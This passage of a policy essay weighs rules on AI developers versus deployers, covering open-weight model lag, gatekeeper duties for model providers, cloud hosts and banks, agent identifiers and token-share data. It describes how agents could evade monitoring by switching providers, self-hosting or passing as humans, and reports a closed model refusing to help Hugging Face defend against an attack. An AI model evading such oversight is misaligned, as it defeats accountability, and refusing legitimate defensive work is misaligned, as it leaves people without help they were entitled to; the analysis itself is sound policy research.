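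This testing requirement would be a rule on large, visible organisations, since few others can train such models. Anthropic's position is therefore a reason to bind developers rather than rely on rules for deployers. The tests would have to apply everywhere, because a model released untested in one country could be used by operators in any other. Amodei accepts that China would have to take part and thinks it might, since it also has reason to fear biological weapons. Even the American arrangements so far fall short of this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk does not seem to cover open ones.

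Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting open models because it sells access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this scrutiny could entrench the largest companies. Days later, Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign. This conflict of interest is a good reason to discount Anthropic's estimates of the danger, but it matters less for the claim that release is irreversible, which AISI also makes.

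### How far open-weight models trail

Small operators can get new capabilities from open-weight models soon after closed models reach them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months. It scored models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The four-month figure is the average gap between the two dates. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one, rather than close enough that chance could explain the difference.

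Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimates that open models trail closed ones by roughly 4.4 months, but it uses a different method. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open models, used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. The closed models' limit doubles every five and a half months, so they take about 4.4 months to improve by that much.

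Both figures are averages, and the gap varies as each side releases new models. Epoch gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. That difference would matter to an operator whose agent has to carry out a long attack without supervision.

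General benchmarks are also a poor guide to dangerous skills. AISI's July estimate of the lag in cyber skills was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated networks that the model had to attack from start to finish. These networks had no active defenders, so the results are less informative about well-protected targets. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the same leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to be significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, put the cyber lag of GLM-5.2's successor at six to seven months. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so it's hard to tell whether the gap is closing.

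AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its cyber results about other capabilities. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the single-event argument is strongest for biology. Amodei considers cyberattacks much less likely than biological attacks to kill people on that scale.

The lag also doesn't measure the cost of using a model. Many of the best open-weight models need a server, which most individuals would have to rent. Mozilla finds that the best model for a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the top of one widely used index, while the best model for one server scores 10 points below it. But Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the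 comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices increase N, the number of people who could try.

For single-event harm, the important date is when a freely available model first makes the catastrophe feasible for someone who wants to cause it. Whether freely available models reach that level four months or ten months after the first closed model, the lag only delays that date and does not prevent the catastrophe.

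### What a few months can buy

AISI sees the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards. This is a strong reply in cyber security.

But repairs only protect people who have installed them. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public and showed where the flaws were. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A few months may be plenty of time for a large software company but far too little for a hospital with old equipment.

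Supporters of open-weight models answer that defenders use them too. When Hugging Face was attacked in July, it first turned to a closed model, which refused to help because of its safeguards. It then used GLM-5.2 to fend off the attack (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). Huang's letter asserted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and would leave the question to testing.

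He is most pessimistic about biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If a defence takes two years to build and work starts when the first closed model becomes dangerous, a four-month lag leaves twenty months in which attackers have the tool before the defence is ready, and a ten-month lag leaves fourteen.

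### A model is only one input

Even with an excellent model, an operator still needs materials, a laboratory and patience. The probability p is the chance that an operator makes an attempt in a given year multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A p of one in a million could mean that one operator in 100,000 tries and a tenth of the attempts succeed. If suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their orders well enough to stop 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, p would fall to one in 100 million. The total risk in the table would then fall from 10.4 per cent to 1.1 per cent before any rule on large firms.

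Screening is nowhere near that good. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote in January 2026, no US federal rule required them to screen for pathogens. He supports such a rule but regards it as a complement to safeguards on models. Still, the rule would cover customers whichever model they used, open or closed, and it would bind a fairly small number of firms that an inspector can find.

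A model's contribution is also hard to interpret without knowing how likely success was before. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. If p was one in a billion, tripling it leaves the 100,000 small operators with a combined risk of 0.03 per cent a year, but if p was one in a million, tripling it raises their combined annual risk from 9.5 to about 26 per cent. The measurements are well over a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

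Amodei thinks the best objection is that hardly anyone may try. A biological weapon could infect its maker and is hard to aim at particular people, and making one takes months of careful work that may be beyond most of the disturbed individuals who would want one. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and organised terrorists have shown patience. These seem good reasons not to rely on a lack of motive, but weaker reasons to assume a high value of p, since a motive can be possible and still be rare among people who run agents.

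### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, draw a different conclusion from the spread of capable models. They expect these models to remain widely available, so they look for ways to reduce risk beyond aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which they consider the most neglected part. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who otherwise favour rules on the largest developers, reached a similar view about critical infrastructure.

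Resilience reduces the risk of single-event harm without anyone having to identify the attacker. Better-protected hospitals and power grids are harder to attack whether the operator is a bank, a shop or a criminal with a downloaded model. In the first example, halving every actor's chance of success would cut the total risk from 10.4 to about 5.4 per cent, a much larger reduction than making ten large firms 90 per cent safer would achieve. Some defences also limit the damage after an attack succeeds. If early detection and rapid vaccination contained most outbreaks, a single release would usually not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

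Whether society can build those defences in time depends on the danger. Amodei favours investment in early detection, air purification and faster vaccines, but expects only limited benefit from them because pathogens spread on their own, while governments have to organise testing, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Until the technology improves, he would rely mainly on prevention, including safeguards on models. Kapoor and his co-authors could reply that safeguards on closed models do not bind anyone who downloads an open one. Both arguments seem right, so society is hardest to protect between the release of a dangerous model and the completion of a defence.

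## The case for making large firms police small ones

A regulator that cannot find a small operator may still be able to find the firms the operator depends on. The individual sending false invoices needs a model, a computer to run the agent, an email account and a bank account to receive the victims' money. Large companies usually supply most of these. On a third view of deployer rules, these companies matter more because they could refuse service to other people's agents than because of how they use their own. Governments already rely on employers and banks to report other people's income to tax authorities, and banks and mailbox providers have helped to cut off spammers.

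### Four conditions for a gatekeeper

An intermediary becomes a gatekeeper when the law expects it to stop misconduct by the people it serves. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit or mainly profit from, but might have prevented. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are among the examples. Kraakman expects such duties to work under four conditions:

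- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will block it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Penalties clearly fail to deter invoice fraudsters, who expect never to face them. Nobody has tried penalties on shops that rank CVs without telling applicants, so they have not failed there, and a letter from the attorney general would probably be enough to make such a shop comply. It may still make sense to require the shop's vendor to keep logs and send notices, but only because the vendor can do it more cheaply.

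Gatekeepers have different incentives to stop fraud. A model provider has a reputation to protect, and a bank that refunds defrauded customers already has reason to look for fraud. A cloud host earns the same fee for an evening's server rental whatever the server does, and the companies that receive the false invoices are not its customers. Judged by incentives alone, the case for a new duty is strongest for hosts. But the duty would work only if hosts could detect and block the fraud.

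### Model providers

A company that hosts a model receives every request its customers' agents send to the model. Few other firms see as much. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026), an article critical of export controls on AI, describes firms that provide access to models as often the best placed to act.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to use this position. In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause one until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account after a suspicious payment. Activity logs record what the agent received and did, so investigators can later trace a harm to its source. A provider can monitor without keeping logs, and some cloud companies were already selling language models to businesses in roughly this way.

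Monitoring suits clear rules, such as a ban on a particular tool or a cap on usage. False invoices are harder to detect. A request for a polite reminder about an overdue payment looks the same whether it comes from a fraudster or an honest plumber. The provider might become suspicious if one customer requests reminders to a thousand different companies, unless the fraudster spreads the requests over several providers.

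Checking customers' identities would help, but providers have only partly begun to do so. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations to show a government-issued identity document before they can build on certain advanced models. Khawam reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's checks could not sort its users by nationality. Even a provider that has verified the organisation behind an account may not know which of that organisation's employees or customers is sending the requests.

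The larger weakness is that a customer turned away by one provider can go elsewhere. Lawfare notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic withdrew its two restricted models. Most of the customers who lost access had done nothing wrong, but a fraudster has the same alternatives and does not need the best model to write invoices.

### Cloud hosts

Chan and colleagues discuss agents that run without a "deployer", their term for a firm that operates an agent and serves it to users. Someone who downloads a model may still rent the machines it runs on, and a large fleet of agents uses enough computing power for the host to notice. If the host can tell that the activity comes from agents, it could ask the customer to prove that they use measures such as identifiers or logs.

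Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, see practical advantages in having cloud companies police their customers. These companies already measure each customer's usage for billing, and they can cut off access immediately. Three American firms run the infrastructure on which most developers train and deploy their models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines what this role would involve technically, including verifying customers' identities, classifying their workloads and accounting for the computing power they use.

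However, the paper concentrates on frontier AI, where the workloads are enormous. The fraudster's agent might need one server for a few hours, and no host would notice such a small customer from the bill. The host would have to read what the agent writes to recognise the fraud. A duty to do that would be much more intrusive than metering, and honest business customers would resist it.

A 2021 executive order sought to make cloud hosts in the United States check their customers. Another in 2023 added reporting on AI, but the government revoked the second order in 2025. In March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein described the requirements as "in flux". The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced computing. These efforts are mainly about foreign customers, and the earlier proposals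 applied only above certain amounts of computing power. They could make it harder for a foreign company to train a powerful model in secret and still not affect a domestic fraudster.

Customers can also move to a host abroad. This is a considerable nuisance for a business with large amounts of data, but a fraudster with one downloaded model can do it in an afternoon.

### Websites and payment firms

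An agent on its operator's own computer still has to use other people's systems to book a flight, order chemicals or move money. Chan and colleagues propose that the firms running those systems could refuse agents without identifiers. A bank, for example, might accept only agents with identifiers from vendors it trusts.

An identifier can be as simple as a line of text in a request that labels it as coming from an agent. A more informative one would point to a particular agent and its "agent card", which might list the underlying model, the tools the agent may use, and the people or firms responsible for it. If several people reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on its transactions to the card and ask the vendor to investigate or shut the agent down. Designers also have to decide who can see the identifier. A bank may need to know whose agent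 is making a payment, while the shop receiving the payment may only need to know that an agent is making it.

Curl and Rozenshtein call such platforms the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. Many of them already have compliance staff because they have to follow consumer law, export controls or rules against money laundering. How reliably they can block an operator depends on how many others sell the same thing. An operator refused an email account can try many other providers, but if only a few firms sell a dangerous material and all of them check their buyers, the operator has nowhere else to buy it.

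In the invoice fraud, an agent identifier would be of little use to the bank, because no agent contacts it. The fraudster's agent emails the victim company, and an employee there makes the payment in the ordinary way. The useful check is on the person who opened the account that receives the money, and it works equally well if the fraudster wrote every invoice without an agent.

### What firms have built

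Companies have built several versions of the identifier since Chan and colleagues wrote. In 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests with a secret key. OpenAI publishes a matching public key, which websites can use to confirm that a request came from the agent. The same year, the payment network Mastercard announced that agents would have to register before they could pay through its service, and its competitor Visa published a protocol that lets merchants check an agent's signature.

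Many websites block automated visitors, so honest vendors have good reason to use these signing schemes to prove that their agents are customers' assistants and not scrapers. But a signature only shows who sent a request and doesn't establish that its purpose is lawful. An operator who gains nothing from being recognised can leave the signature off, which matters only if websites treat unsigned agents worse.

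The law does not yet require large firms to police small ones. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has suggested that AI agents carry the equivalent of licence plates, which would let platforms examine the agents' transactions more closely. In March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein listed this only as a proposal, and described identity checks on buyers of sensitive goods as partial and voluntary. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure of this kind, because ordinary monitoring and enforcement may fail against systems that act at such speed and scale.

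### Control points for published weights

Once a developer publishes a model, operators can get it without going through the developer. Khawam argues that export controls can still work then, but only at the right chokepoints. Those chokepoints depend on what operators need after they have the model.

A small operator first needs a copy of a model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could remove a dangerous model, but by then others will have copied it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* nonetheless argues that safety reviews mean little unless governments find a way to restrict models that fail them. Open-weight models have already escaped export licensing because nobody can practically contain them after release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*.

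Hugging Face has also relied on licences that forbid certain uses, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) explains why these are hard to enforce. A platform can often recognise a pirated film from the file, but a breach of a use licence happens after the download, on a computer the platform cannot see. Many models are also adaptations of other models, so the person who breaches the licence may be several licensees removed from the original developer.

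The operator then needs somewhere to run the model. A government can put duties on companies that host ready-to-use copies, for instance by making them liable if the model has failed a safety review. That would affect anyone who wants to rent the model, including the shop, but not someone who has the file and a machine that can run it.

Governments can also control the hardware that AI runs on. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on physical goods have historically worked far better than those on software and data. Chips are also a convenient target because one company, Nvidia, has between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, by Curl and Rozenshtein's figures. But chip restrictions affect medical research as much as weapons research. They can limit how many agents an operator runs at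 once, though they cannot prevent a single agent from running on a computer the operator already owns.

That leaves the outside services that the agent or its operator must use. Suppose, for illustration, that model providers stop half of all fraud schemes, cloud hosts stop a tenth, and the banks that receive the money stop half, each independently of the others. A fraudster who needs all three succeeds 22.5 per cent of the time. One who runs a downloaded model at home has to get past only the banks and succeeds half the time. If the banks stopped 80 per cent of schemes instead, these success rates would fall to 9 and 20 per cent. Better checks by model providers would not lower the success rate of fraudsters who use downloaded models, and over time more fraudsters would presumably switch to them.

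### Agents that pass as people

A website can refuse agents without identifiers only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. Kolt describes Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025 that used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling much as a person does. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a duty to disclose depends on the honesty of the people least likely to comply.

Chan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that most developers will prefer the interfaces that websites provide for software, because these are faster and more reliable than imitating a person. That is probably true of the shop, but a fraudster will put up with some inconvenience. They also suggest better tests for telling people from machines, but warn that these must withstand more capable agents. Agents have improved a lot since 2024, so such tests look like a poor basis for a legal duty.

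Chan and colleagues' suggestion to require proof of human identity for high-risk actions is more promising. A supplier that knows who is buying a dangerous chemical does not need to know whether that person or their agent filled in the form. The check can still fail if an agent forges an identity document or uses a stolen one, as they acknowledge. But banks and other regulated firms have long had to deal with false documents, and they can ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher.

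### Surveillance and exclusion

The same duties would give a few companies a lot of power over everyone else. If people use agents to shop, write to their doctor and prepare their taxes, records of what the agents did would reveal much about their lives. A handful of firms dominate cloud computing, and Chan and colleagues say that monitoring all of these firms' users would amount to monitoring much of society. The records could also be demanded by governments or stolen. Curl and Rozenshtein worry that officials might turn the power to cut off computing against companies the governing party dislikes.

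Exclusion could be a more common problem than spying. A gatekeeper will refuse too many honest customers if it pays a penalty for admitting a fraudster but loses only a small fee by turning an honest customer away. Hugging Face faced a version of this problem in July 2026, when a closed model's safeguards kept the model from helping the company respond to an attack. Chan and colleagues fear that if useful services accept only agents from certified vendors, people will have to use those vendors' agents, even ones that collect too much data or work badly in the user's language.

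Even an accurate screen would affect many honest people. Imagine a platform that handles a billion transactions, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Its software catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags one honest transaction in a thousand. It would catch 9,000 frauds and flag about a million honest transactions, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Reviewing every flagged transaction might well cost more than Kraakman would call reasonable, while refusing them all would block the honest customers too.

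Chan and colleagues take these dangers seriously. They do not call for their measures to become law at once, and they suggest several ways to limit the harm. Investigators could see totals or anonymised records by default, and get a named person's records only after showing a compelling need or persuading an independent adjudicator. Standards could start out voluntary. A court could count compliance in a user's favour when deciding liability, so services would not have to turn anyone away. That would give a business with assets to lose a reason to comply, but it would not sway a fraudster who expects never to appear in court.

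Some of the other safeguards weaken the policing. To keep small developers from depending on large vendors, Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source identifiers, certified by an independent body. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. This would protect the shop from exclusion. But a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that its holder controls a web address, so fraudulent sites can get one too. To deter fraud, an identifier for agents would have to be tied to a real person, which brings back the privacy problem. Chan and colleagues also suggest the rules could cover only business uses above a certain size. This would exempt individuals and small firms, the operators whom the gatekeepers were meant to reach.

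Limiting the checks to high-risk services creates less conflict. Chan and colleagues give the example of scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. These platforms have relatively few customers, and most can explain who they are and what they are working on, so false alarms would affect few people and a phone call could resolve them. A mistaken approval could also be catastrophic, which justifies more intrusive questions than customers would accept for an ordinary purchase. But this limit would leave much ordinary fraud unchecked, since an operator can commit it with an email account and a downloaded model.

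## How much agent activity passes through firms that rules can reach

The case for binding large firms depends on most agent activity running through them. Several companies can be involved even when the shop's agent answers a simple question about a delivery. One developed the model, another may host it on its servers, and a third may have built the agent and sold it to the shop. A few large companies could dominate one of these layers while millions of small operators make up another. A law like California's SB 53 depends on concentration among developers, and one like Colorado's depends on concentration among deployers.

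### Thirty well-known agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and several other universities, describes 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Almost all of them relied on a few families of models, and most used OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only those three companies and the Chinese developers ran their own models. A duty on the three American companies would therefore have reached most of the agents in the index, whoever built them.

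The researchers chose the 30 from 95 candidates. An agent had to pursue complex goals and act on outside systems with little human oversight. It also had to show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer valued at $1 billion or more, and be a general-purpose product that the public could get and use as supplied. Thirteen of the 30 carry out office workflows for businesses, twelve are chat applications with tools, and five work in a web browser.

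These criteria suit a study of influential products, but they make the index a poor guide to small operators. An agent that someone built at home for their own use could not qualify because it is not a public product. A specialised tool for ranking CVs could not qualify either, even though lawmakers in Europe and Colorado are particularly worried about that use. The index also does not measure how much people use each agent or for what, and the customers of a well-known product may well include fraudsters.

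### Traffic through two gateways

The most detailed public figures for 2026 come from gateways. A gateway gives a customer's software access to many companies' models through one account, so the company that runs it can count the traffic to each model, usually in tokens (short pieces of text, such as a word or part of a word).

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs one such gateway. Open-weight models handled less than 10 per cent of its tokens in December 2025 (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). Their share rose to 36 per cent by July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026), 56 per cent in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026) and more than 70 per cent by mid-October (heise online, *Vercel-Index*, 2026). The AI Agent Index describes the market just before this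 change.

Open-weight models accounted for only 14 per cent of spending in August, while Anthropic alone took 64 per cent. Vaughan-Nichols calculates that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much, on average, as one from an open-weight model. A rule that bound only the developers of closed models would therefore have covered 44 per cent of August's tokens but 86 per cent of spending.

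Both figures are approximate. Vercel estimates spending from list prices. It also counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight labs, so it groups open-weight models from any other lab with closed models.

In July the gateway's total volume grew by 59 per cent, while the open-weight share rose from 29 to 36 per cent. By these figures, the tokens going to all other models still grew by about 43 per cent, so the falling share of closed models does not show that customers abandoned them. Most of the change that month was new activity, and closed models may have lost little existing use to open-weight ones.

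Customers can switch quickly, though. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix in July. Claude Fable 5 returned that month after a three-week suspension under US export controls. Its daily traffic returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it had never used it before. Perhaps many earlier users had found a substitute and stayed with it. Vercel does not report where they went, and some may have chosen another Claude model.

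OpenRouter, a larger gateway, tries to separate agents from people by labelling every key (the code that identifies a customer's software) as agentic, human or mixed each month. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) lists some of the signals it uses, including how often the key calls tools and how quickly one request follows another. Agentic keys accounted for 76 per cent of OpenRouter's 790 trillion tokens in October, up from 8 per cent a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). A key's label is a rough guide to what a customer is doing, but the increase is too large for mislabelling to explain much of it.

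Much of OpenRouter's traffic goes to Chinese models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they led for the thirtieth week in a row in the week ending 22 November. Six of the nine most-used models that week were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion of the gateway's 210 trillion tokens. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. One DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion, or 31 per cent of the gateway's total.

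This market is concentrated, but that does little to help a regulator in Denver if the leading developer is in China and has already published its model. A count of developers therefore has to separate out those a regulator can reach.

### How small the gateways are

Gateways handle a small part of the world's AI traffic. The business-software site SaaStr put the gateway OpenRouter at roughly 1 per cent of global use when OpenRouter expected to process 28 trillion tokens a week. Its weekly volume has since grown more than sevenfold, but the rest of the market has also grown, so its current share is hard to estimate. In October 2025 OpenAI's service for software developers averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, according to the venture capital firm a16z, while OpenRouter was handling a little over 1 trillion a day around the end of that year. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures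 also leave out consumer apps, cloud platforms, and models that companies run on their own premises.

Gateway customers are probably also unusual. People choose a gateway partly because it makes switching easy, so they are likely to be more willing than most to try a cheap model. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, says large companies have only begun to adopt open-weight models. That would help explain why the gateway figures differ from the World Economic Forum's finding that three providers handle most of US enterprises' requests to hosted models.

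Data on ordinary business spending show a smaller change in the same direction as the gateway data. According to Fortune (2026), the spending-management company Ramp found that frontier models' share of American businesses' usage fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. This suggests that interest in cheaper models extends beyond gateway customers, but it does not measure open-weight use, because cheaper models include small closed ones.

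### Open-weight models on company servers

Regulation can still reach open-weight requests made through a gateway, because each one passes through at least two companies, the gateway and the model's host. The customer may never download the model. They pay for each token, much as they would with a closed model, and the host can suspend their account.

Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI are start-ups that specialise in running open models for customers. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models that customers have customised. Those tokens are only part of Fireworks' business, but they exceed all of OpenRouter's traffic. Amazon and Microsoft probably host a lot of open-weight use too, but Lambert has not seen either company publish a breakdown. Databricks, which sells data and AI services to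 large companies, hosts GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models alongside closed ones. A bank could therefore use a Chinese open-weight model on the systems of a supplier it already knows.

Some hosts may be harder to supervise. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) covers a group of hosts from the cryptocurrency industry. Their volume was 7.5 times its January level but still tiny beside that of the mainstream companies, as daily averages show:

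| Service | Period | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service for developers | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion |
| OpenRouter | October 2026 | about 25 trillion |
| OpenRouter | Week ending 22 November 2026 | 30 trillion |
| Fireworks, customised models only | Early November 2026 | over 40 trillion |
| Seven crypto-native providers together | October 2026 | 0.23 trillion |

Companies may count tokens differently, and Lambert calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption very imprecise, so we should compare only rough sizes. These rough sizes still show that a rule on hosts could reach much activity that a rule on American developers would miss.

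How much agent activity a rule on hosts reached would depend more on where the hosts are than on whether the model's weights are public. If a request for a DeepSeek model goes to DeepSeek's own servers, the host is as hard for an American regulator to reach as the developer. If Fireworks runs the same model, the host is an American company with American customers.

### Who the operators are

Ramp's data also provide the strongest evidence that large firms dominate among operators themselves. The top 1 per cent of spenders account for about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, so the average customer in that group spends roughly 400 times as much as the average customer outside it. A regulator could cover most of this spending by inspecting only the top 1 per cent of customers.

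However, some of those large customers are probably not the final operators. A company that sells a customer-service agent to 10,000 shops would appear in the revenue figures as one large spender. Its size helps a government that wants vendors to keep the shops' logs, but it isn't evidence that large firms make most of the decisions, because each shop still decides what its agent is for. The figures also leave out consumers and anyone who uses other companies' models.

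By number, operators are extremely dispersed. OpenRouter's home page advertises more than 250,000 applications and lists more than 4.2 million users in one place and more than 10 million in another. Even 4.2 million is far more than any agency could inspect. But OpenRouter is one company, and an agency could require it to keep records on them all with a single letter.

### Agents on their owners' machines

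There seems to be no reliable public count of self-hosted agents. The obvious one to count would be OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. GitHub shows how many users have starred a project, but some of them may never install it. Download counts are a little better, although one person may download several versions and a company may copy a single download to a thousand machines. Researchers can also scan the internet for computers running the software. A scan finds only machines that answer connections from outside, so it misses agents behind an ordinary home router or a company firewall, and it is least likely to find those run by careful operators.

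Even a perfect count of installations would not measure how much activity is beyond a regulator's reach, because many self-hosted agents still rely on a commercial model or a rented server. Operators who need neither could include both fraudsters and hospitals that want to keep patient data on their premises, and the count would not distinguish between them.

We can still calculate how large this hidden activity would have to be to overturn the premise. Suppose, for illustration, that firms within reach handle 90 of every 100 units of visible activity. If hidden activity is a tenth as large as visible activity, their share of all activity is 90 out of 110, or about 82 per cent. If it is half as large, their share is 60 per cent. Their share falls to 50 per cent only when hidden activity reaches 80 per cent of the visible total.

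Measured in tokens, most agent activity probably passes through some identifiable company. A single start-up serves over 40 trillion tokens a day from data centres full of specialised chips, and individuals own far less of this hardware. The assumption that one regulator can reach these companies is weaker, because much of the recent growth has gone to models from developers in China.

### Tokens, dollars or decisions

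Tokens are a poor measure of what agents do, because an agent sends the model its whole context again at every step, including its instructions, the files it has read and a record of its earlier actions. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 55,000 over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the count. On OpenRouter, this repeated text made up just under 90 per cent of agents' tokens in September, while the models' output and reasoning made up about 1 per cent.

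A twenty-step coding session of this sort, which might fix a minor bug, uses about as many tokens as reading 200 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, which might affect who gets a job. Coding uses more tokens on Vercel's gateway than any other activity, so a token count gives a lot of weight to work that seldom affects anyone outside the company doing it.

Measuring spending instead of tokens corrects for some of this. Customers tend to pay more per token where a mistake would be expensive, and an earlier report by Vercel (2026), on traffic in May, found that back-office and recruiting work cost far more per token than coding or personal assistance. Back-office and recruiting work are also closer to the uses that deployer rules cover. But spending can understate growth in use when prices fall. Between early January and mid-November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold while spending grew only 7.6-fold,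 according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

Cheap crime barely appears in spending data. According to Ramp, American businesses were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens by September. If a false invoice takes 500 tokens, a million tokens covers 2,000 invoices. Newly written text costs more than the average token, so those invoices might cost a few dollars to produce, while the victims could lose thousands of times as much.

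Tool calls might be a closer measure of actions, since an agent needs a tool to send an email or make a payment. In May, just under a quarter of requests on Vercel's gateway ended in a tool call, and these requests accounted for well over half of the tokens. But many tool calls only open a file or run a search, so a better measure would count consequential actions, such as loans refused, applicants rejected, payments made and messages sent to strangers.

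Anyone who thinks it is enough to bind large firms should want that count for deployer rules, because the share of consequential actions covered is the closest of these measures to the share of additive harm covered. Until the count exists, spending is a tolerable substitute for measuring decisions at banks and national employers, which can afford expensive models for serious work. Spending is also a fair guide for people concerned mainly with the most capable models, since these tend to cost the most. Neither use supports the claim that rules reach most fraud.

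If catastrophic risk lies with small operators, it depends on how many people could run a sufficiently capable model without any company being able to stop them, and how many of those people would want to cause a catastrophe. Shares of tokens or spending are nearly irrelevant, because even if firms that rules can reach handled 99.9 per cent of tokens, the remaining 0.1 per cent could still come from 100,000 people.

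A government that wants large firms to police small ones needs to know how many small operators depend on a vendor, gateway or host within its reach, and how easily they could replace it. Customers can easily switch models on Vercel's gateway, which could weaken duties on individual model providers. It would have less effect on a duty placed on the gateway, because a customer who changes from Claude to DeepSeek there keeps the same account.

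### The missing data

Model companies and hosts already have much of the data needed to estimate these shares. Google publishes token totals with its earnings, as Lambert notes, but the totals don't show how much comes from agents or from small customers. Large developers and hosts could report tokens and tool calls by customer size, counting resellers separately. Hosts could also report which developers' models they run and in which countries. A regulator could then estimate how much visible activity a rule on each layer would reach, without seeing any customer's messages.

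Measuring hidden activity requires other methods. Researchers could ask a random sample of businesses what agents they run, on whose models and on whose machines. This survey would probably find shops that use agents, since they have no reason to lie, but it would not find fraudsters. It would also show how many consequential decisions agents make at firms too small to appear in sales figures.

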